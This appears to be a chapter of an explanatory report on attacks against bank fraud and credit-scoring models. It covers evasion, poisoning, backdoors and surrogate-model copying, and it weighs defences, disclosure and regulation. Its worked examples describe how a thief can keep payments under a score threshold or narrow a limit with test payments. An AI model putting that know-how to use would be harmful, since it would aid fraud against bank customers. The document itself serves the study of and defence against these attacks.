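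## How does this differ from an attack on conventional software?

A thief can also rob a bank's customers by breaking into its software. One of the oldest methods is *database injection*. Suppose a bank's website lets customers search their past payments by name. The program inserts the search text into a command and sends it to the database. If the program doesn't keep the search text separate from the command's instructions, a visitor can type text that the database treats as instructions, and the database may return other people's records.

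The thief in the invented payment-score example sends himself one and a half times a customer's usual amount without doing anything of this kind. He enters the sum in the amount field, and the payment passes because its score of 0.29 is just under the threshold.

| | Database injection | Payment altered to pass a score |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A command that the visitor has no right to give | A payment in the form the bank expects |
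| Flaw | A coding error | An estimate that is too low for some frauds |
| Evidence | Requests and commands that normal use doesn't produce | An ordinary payment record, and perhaps a later complaint |
| Reproducibility | The same request works on any copy of the same version | The same payment may score differently tomorrow |
| Repair | Correct the code | Retrain the model or move the threshold |
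| Proof of repair | The code shows that the database can't read the input as a command | Results on a sample of payments |

### Using the front door

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the computers that run a model to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

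The taxonomy groups attacks on predictive models, including fraud and credit models, by what the attacker wants. Evasion is an attack on *integrity*, because it makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. An attack on *availability* makes the model useless to others, for example by training it to block so many genuine customers that the bank has to switch it off. An attack on *privacy* extracts the training data or the model itself. Security specialists have long used nearly the same three categories for conventional attacks, so the difference is in how the attacks are carried out. A black-box attacker, as Vassilev and colleagues define the term, needs only the interfaces that the system offers for normal use.

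One example comes from American unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the company's face recognition as part of a $2.5 million fraud, by wearing various wigs in the face pictures the system required.

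### Lying and breaking in

An input can be illegal even if the system accepts it. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalises unauthorised access to a computer, while the Fraud Act 2006 criminalises dishonest false statements made for gain, including those submitted to a machine. An applicant who lies about her income to an automated lender can therefore commit fraud even if nobody reads the form. The maximum sentence for fraud is ten years, compared with two for basic unauthorised access.

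American federal law makes a similar distinction. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to look at information on a computer doesn't exceed his authorised access by looking at it for an improper purpose. Lying to a bank on a loan application is a crime under a different statute.

A thief who logs in with a stolen password and sends himself money commits both kinds of offence, but an applicant who borrows from friends for a day to raise her savings balance may commit neither, depending on what the lender asked her.

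### When is a wrong decision a bug?

The search page has a clear requirement to show a customer only her own payments. One search that returns someone else's payments proves that the program is faulty.

One fraud that passes with a score of 0.29 doesn't prove that the model has a bug. The score means that about 29 in 100 such payments are fraudulent, and the bank has decided to accept that risk. If 60 in 100 turned out to be fraudulent, the score would be wrong, because chance would rarely move the count by more than about nine. The evidence against the model would then be the whole group of payments rather than any single one.

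A bank can set some rules for individual decisions. The score has to lie between 0 and 1, and a lender may require that a higher income never raises an applicant's estimated risk. Two applications that differ only in income could then expose a bug. But the bank needs a model because no one can write down the correct decision for every possible payment.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide now under revision, lists ways that AI risks differ from software risks. According to NIST, the true answer may be unavailable or may not exist, and testers may have trouble deciding what to test. NIST adds that standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped, and that side effects are hard to predict or detect except through statistics. Missing answers are more of a problem for loans than for payments, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would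 have repaid.

### What the records show

An injection attack can leave odd text in the website's logs and cause the program to issue database commands it never normally would. An intruder with enough access may delete these traces. A thief who alters a payment can't delete the bank's record of it, which includes the amount, the payee and the device, so in one respect the bank has better evidence. But nothing in that record distinguishes the altered payment from a genuine one.

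Inspecting inputs more closely may not stop these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting inputs altered to fool a model is as hard as building a model that such inputs don't fool. In fraud detection, for example, a bank with a program that reliably picked out altered payments could block them, so that program would be a better fraud model than the one the bank already had.

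Reproducing the error is harder too. An engineer can rerun the suspicious search on a copy of the website. To reproduce a score, she needs the version of the model and the value of every signal from the time of the payment. If she sends the thief's payment again a week later, the payee is no longer new and the bank may have retrained the model. She can't necessarily rebuild the old model from the old data either, because many training methods use random numbers.

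### A patch and a retrained model

The standard fix for the search page is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as a name to look for. This works for any text a visitor could enter and doesn't change ordinary searches. An engineer can confirm that the fix works by reading a few lines of code.

Retraining changes many decisions at once. Suppose fraudsters have recently worked mostly from unfamiliar devices. In the new training data, payments from unfamiliar devices look riskier than before and those from familiar devices look safer. The retrained model adds 2.0 for an unfamiliar device instead of 1.2, and its constant falls from −4 to −4.3. For a customer who usually spends 40 euros, the limits for a payment to a new payee change as follows:

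| Device | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | €63 | €38 |
| Familiar | €123 | €138 |

The thief with his own computer can still steal, but 25 euros less than before. If he buys a stolen device profile, he can take 15 euros more than before. A customer who has just bought a phone can no longer send her usual 40 euros to someone new. The retrained model may well be better overall, since it fits the recent data, but it reduces one kind of fraud while allowing larger thefts of another kind and creating false positives.

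The bank can measure these effects on past payments, but fraudsters may respond with payments that don't resemble past ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team got past ten published methods for detecting altered inputs and another got past 13 defences. Much of this work concerned images, so the numbers don't apply to banks. The results still give some reason for caution, because the researchers who proposed those defences had also tested them and thought they worked.

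Mathematical guarantees for models exist, but they require a lot of computation for large models and usually cover only small changes to an input. A fraudster can make larger changes, such as halving the amount. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, which often has formal proofs of security. Most banking software has no such proofs, so a fairer comparison is with a single patch, which removes one flaw but may leave others in the program.

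### Vulnerability reports for models

Researchers who find a flaw in a software product can request a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. By spring 2026 the CVE catalogue had 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They advise against counting the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rules don't mention fraud models here, but fraud scoring is imperfect by design, so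 the ability to alter a payment to pass a score probably wouldn't count as a vulnerability unless one of those exceptions applied.

Under this reading, a fraud that scores 0.29 gets no CVE number. A product that gave a low score to every payment with a misspelt currency code might get one, because that would be an implementation flaw. A purchased credit model with a backdoor might also get one, since the CVE Program allows numbers for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

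At least one model has a CVE number, the kind assigned to software vulnerabilities, for a weakness close to evasion. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of it. The filter put its scores in the headers of the emails it checked, and CVE-2019-20634 describes how an attacker could collect those scores to copy the model and write emails that scored better. Withholding the scores is a conventional fix for that part of the problem.

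Companies disagree about whether the CVE catalogue should cover models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that in most cases the real vulnerabilities are in the programs that load and use a model, so those programs should get the CVE numbers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* agrees that evasion and poisoning fall outside the catalogue, but treats this as a gap to fill. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and NVIDIA's proposal would reduce the number of flaws attributed to NVIDIA.

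A CVE working group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get CVE numbers, according to CVE Board minutes from before the programme's 2025 conference. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) still considered it unclear whether the programme was ready for such flaws. He used AI agents to sort CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and those involving attacks on a model's behaviour.

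A vulnerability number would often be of little use for a bank's own model anyway, because it mainly lets everyone who runs a product know what to fix, and only one bank runs this model. Disclosure policies also commonly keep a flaw secret until the supplier has a fix. If a researcher published a pattern that had got past one bank's model, that bank might already have retrained the model, but the pattern could still work at other banks.

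Other catalogues describe methods of attack instead of flaws in particular products. NIST's taxonomy gives evasion the code NISTAML.022, and the research organisation MITRE lists demonstrated attacks in its ATLAS database. A bank can use these catalogues to decide what to test, but not to determine whether its own model is vulnerable.

### Gaming a hand-written rule

Much of the contrast so far has little to do with machine learning. Suppose a bank investigator writes a rule that blocks payments of 500 euros or more to a new payee. A thief who learns the rule sends 499 euros. His input is permitted, the code has no error, and the payment record looks ordinary. If the bank lowers the limit to 400 euros, he can send 399, and the bank will block more payments from genuine customers.

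People gamed financial rules long before banks used learned models. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to do this to avoid the report, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

Software engineers call the wider problem abuse of *business logic*, which means using a program's functions as written to get a result its owner didn't intend. If an online shop gives every new customer a 10-euro voucher, someone may open 50 accounts. Patching coding errors won't stop him, because he isn't exploiting one.

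Real attacks on models can be just as simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. None required the optimisation methods common in laboratory attacks. The study couldn't include pages that the detector had confidently passed, so it may have missed more sophisticated attacks.

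The objection is largely right. Injection differs from gaming mainly because the injector gives a command he isn't allowed to give, whether the bank uses rules or a model. Many banks use both, so a fraudster has to get past both, as in the fraud engine that *FRAUD-RLA* assumes.

A rule can be easier to game than a model. If a thief knows that a rule's limit for payments to a new payee is below 1,000 euros, ten test payments to different new payees would narrow it to about one euro. That limit would apply to every customer, whereas a model's limit depends on the customer's history.

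### What learned models add

A rule that blocks payments of 500 euros or more doesn't change when 499-euro frauds get through. A model may become more lenient towards such payments, because the bank retrains it on data that include undetected frauds. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that even many fraudsters working together could normally add enough payments to affect a model, given how many a bank processes every day. But they point out that retraining can give the latest data disproportionate influence, which would make poisoning easier.

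Learned models can also be hard to read. Anyone who sees the 500-euro rule knows that 499 euros will pass. Nobody could find all the gaps by reading a model with 250 decision trees, like the one Mestre and colleagues profile. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they can often audit open-source software. This is a difference of degree, since a short credit scorecard is as easy to read as a rule, and a bank with 2,000 overlapping rules may not know what they do together.

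Finally, attacks can transfer from one model to another. A fraudster who learns that one bank's limit is 500 euros still doesn't know another's, which might be 300 or 800. But models that learn the same task from similar data may make similar mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which different models learned overlapping boundaries between classes. They also cite research that attributes successful transfer to the vulnerability of the target and the complexity of the surrogate. Rules can also share gaps if banks buy them from the same supplier.

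### When an intruder alters the model

A conventional intrusion can also be the first step in an attack on a model, because a trained model is usually stored as a file of numbers. Suppose an intruder gets into the server and lowers the weight for an unfamiliar device from 1.2 to 0.2. The thief's limit rises from 63 euros to 113, and the altered model still runs normally.

The bank can detect this change more easily than poisoning. If it recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file (a short code calculated from the contents), the altered file's fingerprint will be different. The bank can then restore the original and use the fingerprint to prove it is the approved file. It still has to find out how the intruder got in and, before it next retrains the model, correct the labels of any frauds that passed in the meantime.

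A fingerprint doesn't help if the model was already corrupt when the bank approved and fingerprinted it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may tamper with the training code, such as its random number generator, or with the outside software libraries it uses.

An intruder may also copy the file without changing it. If he can also work out the signals, he can then test as many payments as he likes on his own computer without losing any cards. The break-in may leave traces in the server's logs, but the payments he sends afterwards will look like any others that pass.

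## Which defences work, and does secrecy help?

Banks and card companies keep their fraud models secret, which costs them little and forces fraudsters to spend money learning how the models work. In the earlier example, a fraudster whose pattern stopped working after ten attempts recovered only half of the 1,800 euros he had spent finding it. If the bank had published its model, he would have spent nothing finding the pattern and gained 900 euros.

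### The dispute over secrecy

Secrecy protects a model only until people learn its rules. An employee can give away a threshold in one conversation, and the man with 30 SIM cards worked out enough of a lender's rule from its approvals. Lenders owe applicants explanations, so they can't keep a credit model as secret as a fraud model. Secrecy also hides mistakes from the people they affect. An applicant with a wrong Equifax score in 2022 could check every account on her credit report, but not how Equifax calculated the score.

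Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe how people game credit scores and other systems, and how the designers respond with countermoves. They conclude that laws affecting gaming and countermoves have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy, so a law that makes scores more accurate may still be unfair.

Two other law professors, Cofone and Strandburg, think companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), they argue that people can game a model only if it relies on signals loosely tied to what the lender wants to know, and only if people can change those signals and understand how the model combines them.

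Some facts about a model are safe to publish because applicants can't use them to game it. For example, a lender can disclose that its model predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind, and outsiders can then debate whether that is the right outcome to predict. Cofone and Strandburg think lenders could often also show people the data held about them and say where it came from.

They add that complex models are hard to game because an applicant may have to change many signals together. But in the German loan data, one changed answer cut an applicant's risk score by more than half, and officers at the European bank got loans approved by leaving out debts. In both cases someone could enter a false value. Cofone and Strandburg consider false entries unlikely when people have no part in recording their data, which is true of a credit bureau's files but not of an application form.

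### When disclosure leads to real improvement

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures the damage from disclosure by dividing the designer's loss when the rule is public by the loss when it is secret. If loss is the typical prediction error, the ratio in the Nairobi experiment is about 1.23 for the ordinary rule and 1.11 for the manipulation-aware one.

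The ratio could fall below 1 if a public rule led people to improve what the designer cares about. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how this might happen. In its model, a firm wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent directly, so it relies on two signals. One is education, which makes any worker more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other, such as wearing glasses, has no effect on the work but is more common among talented people. Applicants don't know that glasses count while the rule is secret, but once it is public, everyone wears them and they no longer help the firm identify talent.

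Losing that signal can still help the firm. In an invented example that fits the model's assumptions, 50 of 100 applicants are talented. The firm pays each hire 100. A talented worker produces 150 and an untalented one nothing, and education adds 40 to the output of either. Of the talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the rest.

While the rule is secret, the firm hires everyone with glasses. It makes 50 on each of 40 talented workers and loses 100 on each of ten others, for a profit of 1,000. If studying costs a talented person 60, she won't bother, because an 80% chance of earning 100 is worth 80 to her, and studying would leave her with only 40. Once the rule is public, she can get hired only through education. If studying costs the untalented 110, which is more than the wage, only the talented study, and the firm makes 90 on each of 50 workers, or 4,500.

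| Cost of studying (talented / untalented) | Output added by education | Firm's profit, rule secret | Firm's profit, rule public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 110 | 40 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| 50 / 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 50 / 60 | 30 | 1,000 | 500 |

In the last two rows, everybody studies and gets hired. The firm then gains from disclosure only if education adds more than 35 to a worker's output. The talented applicants do worse in all three rows because they used to get jobs without studying. Wang and colleagues likewise find that in most cases where the firm prefers disclosure, the applicants prefer secrecy.

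The result depends on what applicants expect of one another. With the numbers in the first row, talented applicants might also study under a secret rule if they all expected one another to do so, and the firm would then make 4,500 whether or not the rule was secret.

In lending, paying off debt could correspond to education, and a phone's battery level to the glasses. Disclosure harms accuracy if applicants respond mainly by changing their battery level, but leads to real improvement if they pay off debt. Card fraud has no equivalent of education, because nothing a thief does can make a payment with a stolen card genuine. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for fraud thresholds than for the parts of a credit score that reflect an applicant's finances.

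### A yardstick for defences

The simplest defence is a stricter threshold. If the bank in the invented payment-score example lowered its threshold from 0.30 to 0.20, the most a thief could send to a new payee from an unfamiliar device would fall from 63 euros to 36. But a customer with a new phone could no longer send her usual 40 euros to someone new.

A defence should stop more fraud than a stricter threshold that refuses the same number of genuine customers. Studies often leave out this comparison, as Paladini and colleagues did when they tested their countermeasure to poisoning.

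### Signals that are expensive to fake

Cofone and Strandburg explain that a good signal is easy to acquire for people who have the quality it measures and hard for those who don't. A signal that is equally hard for everyone to acquire doesn't distinguish the two groups.

In the earlier savings example, the lender's best response to applicants who borrowed money for a day was a threshold of 700 euros. That excluded 20 sound applicants and earned the lender 4,000 euros. Suppose the lender checks the average balance over three months instead, and borrowing for that long costs 80 euros for every 100 added, twice as much as before. A loan is worth 100 euros to the risky applicants, so they now add at most 125 euros. With a threshold of 600 euros, the lender accepts all 60 sound applicants and no risky ones, and earns 6,000 euros.

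People without three months of records lose out. If ten of the sound applicants had just opened their accounts, the lender would refuse them and earn 5,000.

A signal can also become cheaper to fake, as a familiar device did once criminals could buy stolen device profiles.

Manipulation-aware scoring rules have had the most realistic test of any defence. In Nairobi, such a rule did better than an ordinary one even when participants could see the formulas.

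### Limits on repeated attempts

In the earlier example, five test payments narrowed the possible range for the bank's limit to 5 euros, but two would have left it at 40 euros. A bank that blocks a card after two refusals therefore keeps the thief from learning much with that card.

A fraudster can continue with another card, however. The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* got a new card for every attempt and learned only whether the payment passed, so a limit of one attempt per card and refusals without reasons would not have affected his results. To slow him down, the bank would have to link attempts made with different cards, perhaps through a shared device or receiving account. It would then sometimes block honest customers who share a computer or pay the same popular shop.

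Withholding the exact score has a clearer benefit. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 20 times as many answers to copy a logistic model when they saw only decisions rather than scores. Vague refusals burden honest customers more. If the bank sends the same message for a high fraud score as for an empty account, the customer doesn't know whether to call the bank or transfer money into the account.

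The loans studied by Berg and colleagues suggest that limiting attempts could cost a lender more than it saves. Under the bank's old threshold, 12.2% of loans that had barely passed after three or more attempts defaulted within a year. If the bank had refused those applications after two attempts, it would have avoided about 12 defaults per 100 loans but turned away 88 borrowers who didn't default in that year. With the profits assumed in the savings example (100 euros earned on a repaid loan, 500 lost on a default), the bank would save 6,100 euros per 100 loans and give up about 8,800.

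Sending the third attempt to a colleague who checks the documents would probably work better than refusing it. But officers who knew of a two-attempt limit might learn from other applications which figures to enter first.

### Training on altered loan applications

In *adversarial training*, a lender adds altered applications to its training data, labelled with their true outcomes, so that the model learns to recognise them. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested this on 396,030 LendingClub loans, about a fifth of which were not repaid. They compared a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer adapted to tabular data.

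They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every signal it can by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes up to 40 smaller steps within the same overall limit. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum, which resembles bad data more than deliberate deception.

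The attacks could alter only an applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and share of available credit in use. The noise could also change the loan's purpose and the applicant's ZIP code. These limits are more realistic than those in many studies, although lenders can usually get credit balances from a bureau instead of relying on the applicant.

FGSM and PGD could change each signal by up to a tenth of its range. The size of the lie this allows depends on which extreme values the researchers removed first. The highest income in the raw data was 8.7 million dollars, and if that value was kept, a tenth of the range would be about 870,000 dollars.

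For each type of model, the researchers trained one version on ordinary loans and five others on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered loans. They altered the loans with a different attack for each of four versions, and combined the four attacks for the fifth. The table compares the ordinary version with the combined one. Each cell gives the percentage of all loans classified correctly, then the percentage of bad loans caught.

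| Model and training | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 82.3 / 75.8 | 80.1 / 65.0 | 78.4 / 56.2 | 79.3 / 73.7 |
| Logistic, combined | 82.0 / 74.6 | 83.7 / 83.4 | 82.3 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 72.2 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 81.5 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 69.8 | 81.0 / 75.1 | 78.6 / 74.8 |
| Neural network, combined | 83.4 / 71.9 | 84.2 / 75.7 | 83.1 / 70.5 | 80.7 / 69.6 |
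| Transformer, ordinary | 82.4 / 75.9 | 80.4 / 65.6 | 77.4 / 50.5 | 79.5 / 73.9 |
| Transformer, combined | 82.5 / 75.0 | 86.5 / 95.4 | 82.6 / 75.6 | 79.9 / 72.8 |

The results for PGD were within one percentage point of those for FGSM in every row.

Accuracy doesn't reflect most of the damage, because a lender that approved everyone would be right about 80% of the time. The DeepFool attack lowered the ordinary transformer's accuracy by only five points, but it cut the share of bad loans the model caught from 76% to 51%.

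With combined training, the transformer caught 95% of bad loans under FGSM attack, up from 66%, but this may not show that the defence works. The transformer caught only 75% when nobody had altered the data, and a successful attack should make bad loans harder to catch.

The logistic model helps explain this. After training on FGSM alone, it caught 71.0% of unaltered bad loans and 86.8% of altered ones. An FGSM attack designed against this defended model could not have raised the share caught, because FGSM moves each signal in the direction that lowers a logistic model's estimate of the risk. The researchers apparently designed the test attacks against a different model, probably the undefended one.

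Niewzwaag and colleagues' explanation is that the defended models learned to recognise the fixed shift that FGSM and PGD produce. The models accepted the same share of good loans with and without these attacks, which suggests that only bad loans were altered. If so, the alteration itself would have marked a loan as bad. This signal would fail if creditworthy applicants also embellished their forms, or if a risky applicant who knew about the defence made a different change.

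Training against one kind of attack also gave little protection against an unrelated one. The transformer trained on noise caught only 47% of bad loans under DeepFool, slightly fewer than the undefended version did. Niewzwaag and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend training on several attacks when a lender doesn't know which to expect.

They also report that the defence only slightly reduced the accuracy of the neural network and the transformer on unaltered loans. For the transformer trained on FGSM, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of bad loans it caught fell from 76% to 68%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, it refused about 2,300 fewer good borrowers and accepted about 900 more bad ones. With the same assumed profits, a lender would gain about 230,000 euros from the extra good borrowers and lose about 450,000 on the extra bad ones.

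The lender could probably undo most of this loss by moving the threshold, because the chance that the transformer ranked a random good loan as safer than a random bad one fell only from 90.5% to 90.1%.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another American lending platform. On these loans, the neural network ranked such pairs correctly only 70% of the time, and FGSM reduced this to 59%. Training on loans altered by FGSM raised it to 81% under attack, again higher than on unaltered loans. The pattern therefore held on a second dataset, but this does not show that the defence would work against an applicant who expected it.

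### Several models with different signals

A bank can require a payment to pass two models. Suppose each model alone would let through 20% of a fraudster's payments. If the models make independent mistakes, only 4% pass both, and his average profit per attempt falls from 92 euros to 12. If they make the same mistakes, his profit stays at 92 euros. If each model wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments, the bank could refuse nearly 2% of them.

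Different types of model can still make the same mistakes. Djilani and colleagues altered risky loan applications to pass one neural network. Most of them also passed a random forest, but another neural network, STG, caught most of them. All these models used the same signals, and the attacker wasn't trying to pass two at once. An attacker who knew about two models could build a surrogate for each and submit only the applications that passed both surrogates.

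Different signals should make that harder. A second model might check the receiving account and flag it if several customers had paid it for the first time in the same week. The thief would then need more mule accounts, which cost money. But the account of a roofer who had just started his own business would look much the same.

The banks that stopped PayPal's faulty debits are a real example of such an independent check.

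### Approving a random sample

A lender can find out whether its model refuses sound applicants by approving a random few of those the model refuses. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 people a month, of whom 400 would default, and the lender gives 2% of the 1,000 loans anyway. Of these 20 borrowers, 12 repay and earn the lender 1,200 euros, and eight default and cost it 4,000. The sample therefore costs the lender 2,800 euros a month and leaves eight people with a default on their credit records.

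In an earlier example, a corrupted model caused the lender to reject an extra 100 applicants a month who were as creditworthy as its other customers, only 5% of whom defaulted. At the profits assumed here, the lender would unknowingly forgo 7,000 euros a month.

Whether the sample would reveal this depends on what those 100 people have in common. If they all live in one region, about 12 of them would receive loans over six months. At the 40% default rate usual among refused applicants, about five should default. If none or only one did, the lender would have good reason to suspect the model, since so few defaults would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But the lender might have to wait a year or more for the outcomes. If the 100 had nothing in common, the default rate in the whole sample would fall only from 40% to 37%, too little to notice with about 20 loans a month.

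For payments, the bank could let through a random 2% of those it would otherwise block. But the thief in the earlier profit example broke even at a pass rate of 1.6%, so he would profit even if the model caught everything he tried. The bank would have to let a smaller share through or exclude large payments.

Calling customers is safer, but calling them about randomly chosen approved payments would find very little fraud. At the European rate of one fraud in 6,500 card payments, a bank that checked 100 payments a day would find one fraud about every 65 days. The bank would do better to check more of the payments that score just below the threshold, then correct for having chosen them more often.

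### Controls on data, versions and thresholds

Banks can also control changes to a model by requiring each new version to score a fixed set of old payments before it goes live, and having someone explain any large difference from the old scores. Suppose the set at the bank in the poisoning example included a payment of 1.6 times the usual amount to a new payee from an unfamiliar device. The old model would score it 0.31 and block it, while the poisoned one would score it 0.22 and let it through.

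Such a check would probably have exposed the Equifax error too. If 12% of scores were wrong, as Freddie Mac thought possible, rescoring 100 randomly chosen people with the old and new code would have had only about a three-in-a-million chance of missing the problem.

However, ordinary retraining also changes limits, so the check can't distinguish poisoning from useful learning, and staff would have to investigate many harmless differences. An attacker who knew which payments were in the set could also evade the check by poisoning the model only for other payments.

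A bank could also leave recent payments out of the training data until most disputes have arrived. This would exclude some frauds wrongly labelled as genuine, but the model would not be trained on the latest fraud. Even a week's delay hurt performance in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests.

Threshold changes are easier to control. If two people have to approve each change and the system records it, an insider needs an accomplice. But requiring two approvals also slows the bank's response when it has to tighten the threshold during an attack.

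### What American supervisors expect

American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, advises banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent experts question them, test them before first use, and compare their predictions with actual outcomes. It also advises banks to consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions, which matters if a bank relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

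The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes hand-written rules that have no statistical basis.

Although many of these practices would help against attacks, the guidance doesn't mention deliberate manipulation. A bank could follow the advice on testing a supplier's model and still miss a backdoor.

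The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. Both agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the April guidance.

The OCC has since covered those systems in a separate framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from a presidential order, and lists credit decisions and fraud detection among its uses. But it refers examiners to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agents, including most of the scoring models described so far. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) dates the framework to 4 November and notes that it creates no new requirements.

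### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding and addresses attacks more directly. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Niewzwaag and colleagues note, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

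In July 2026, an amending law postponed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 could therefore require a company like Revolut, which adapted one underlying model to both tasks, to protect the credit version against evasion and poisoning but not the fraud version. Other laws and the company's own losses still give it reasons to protect both.
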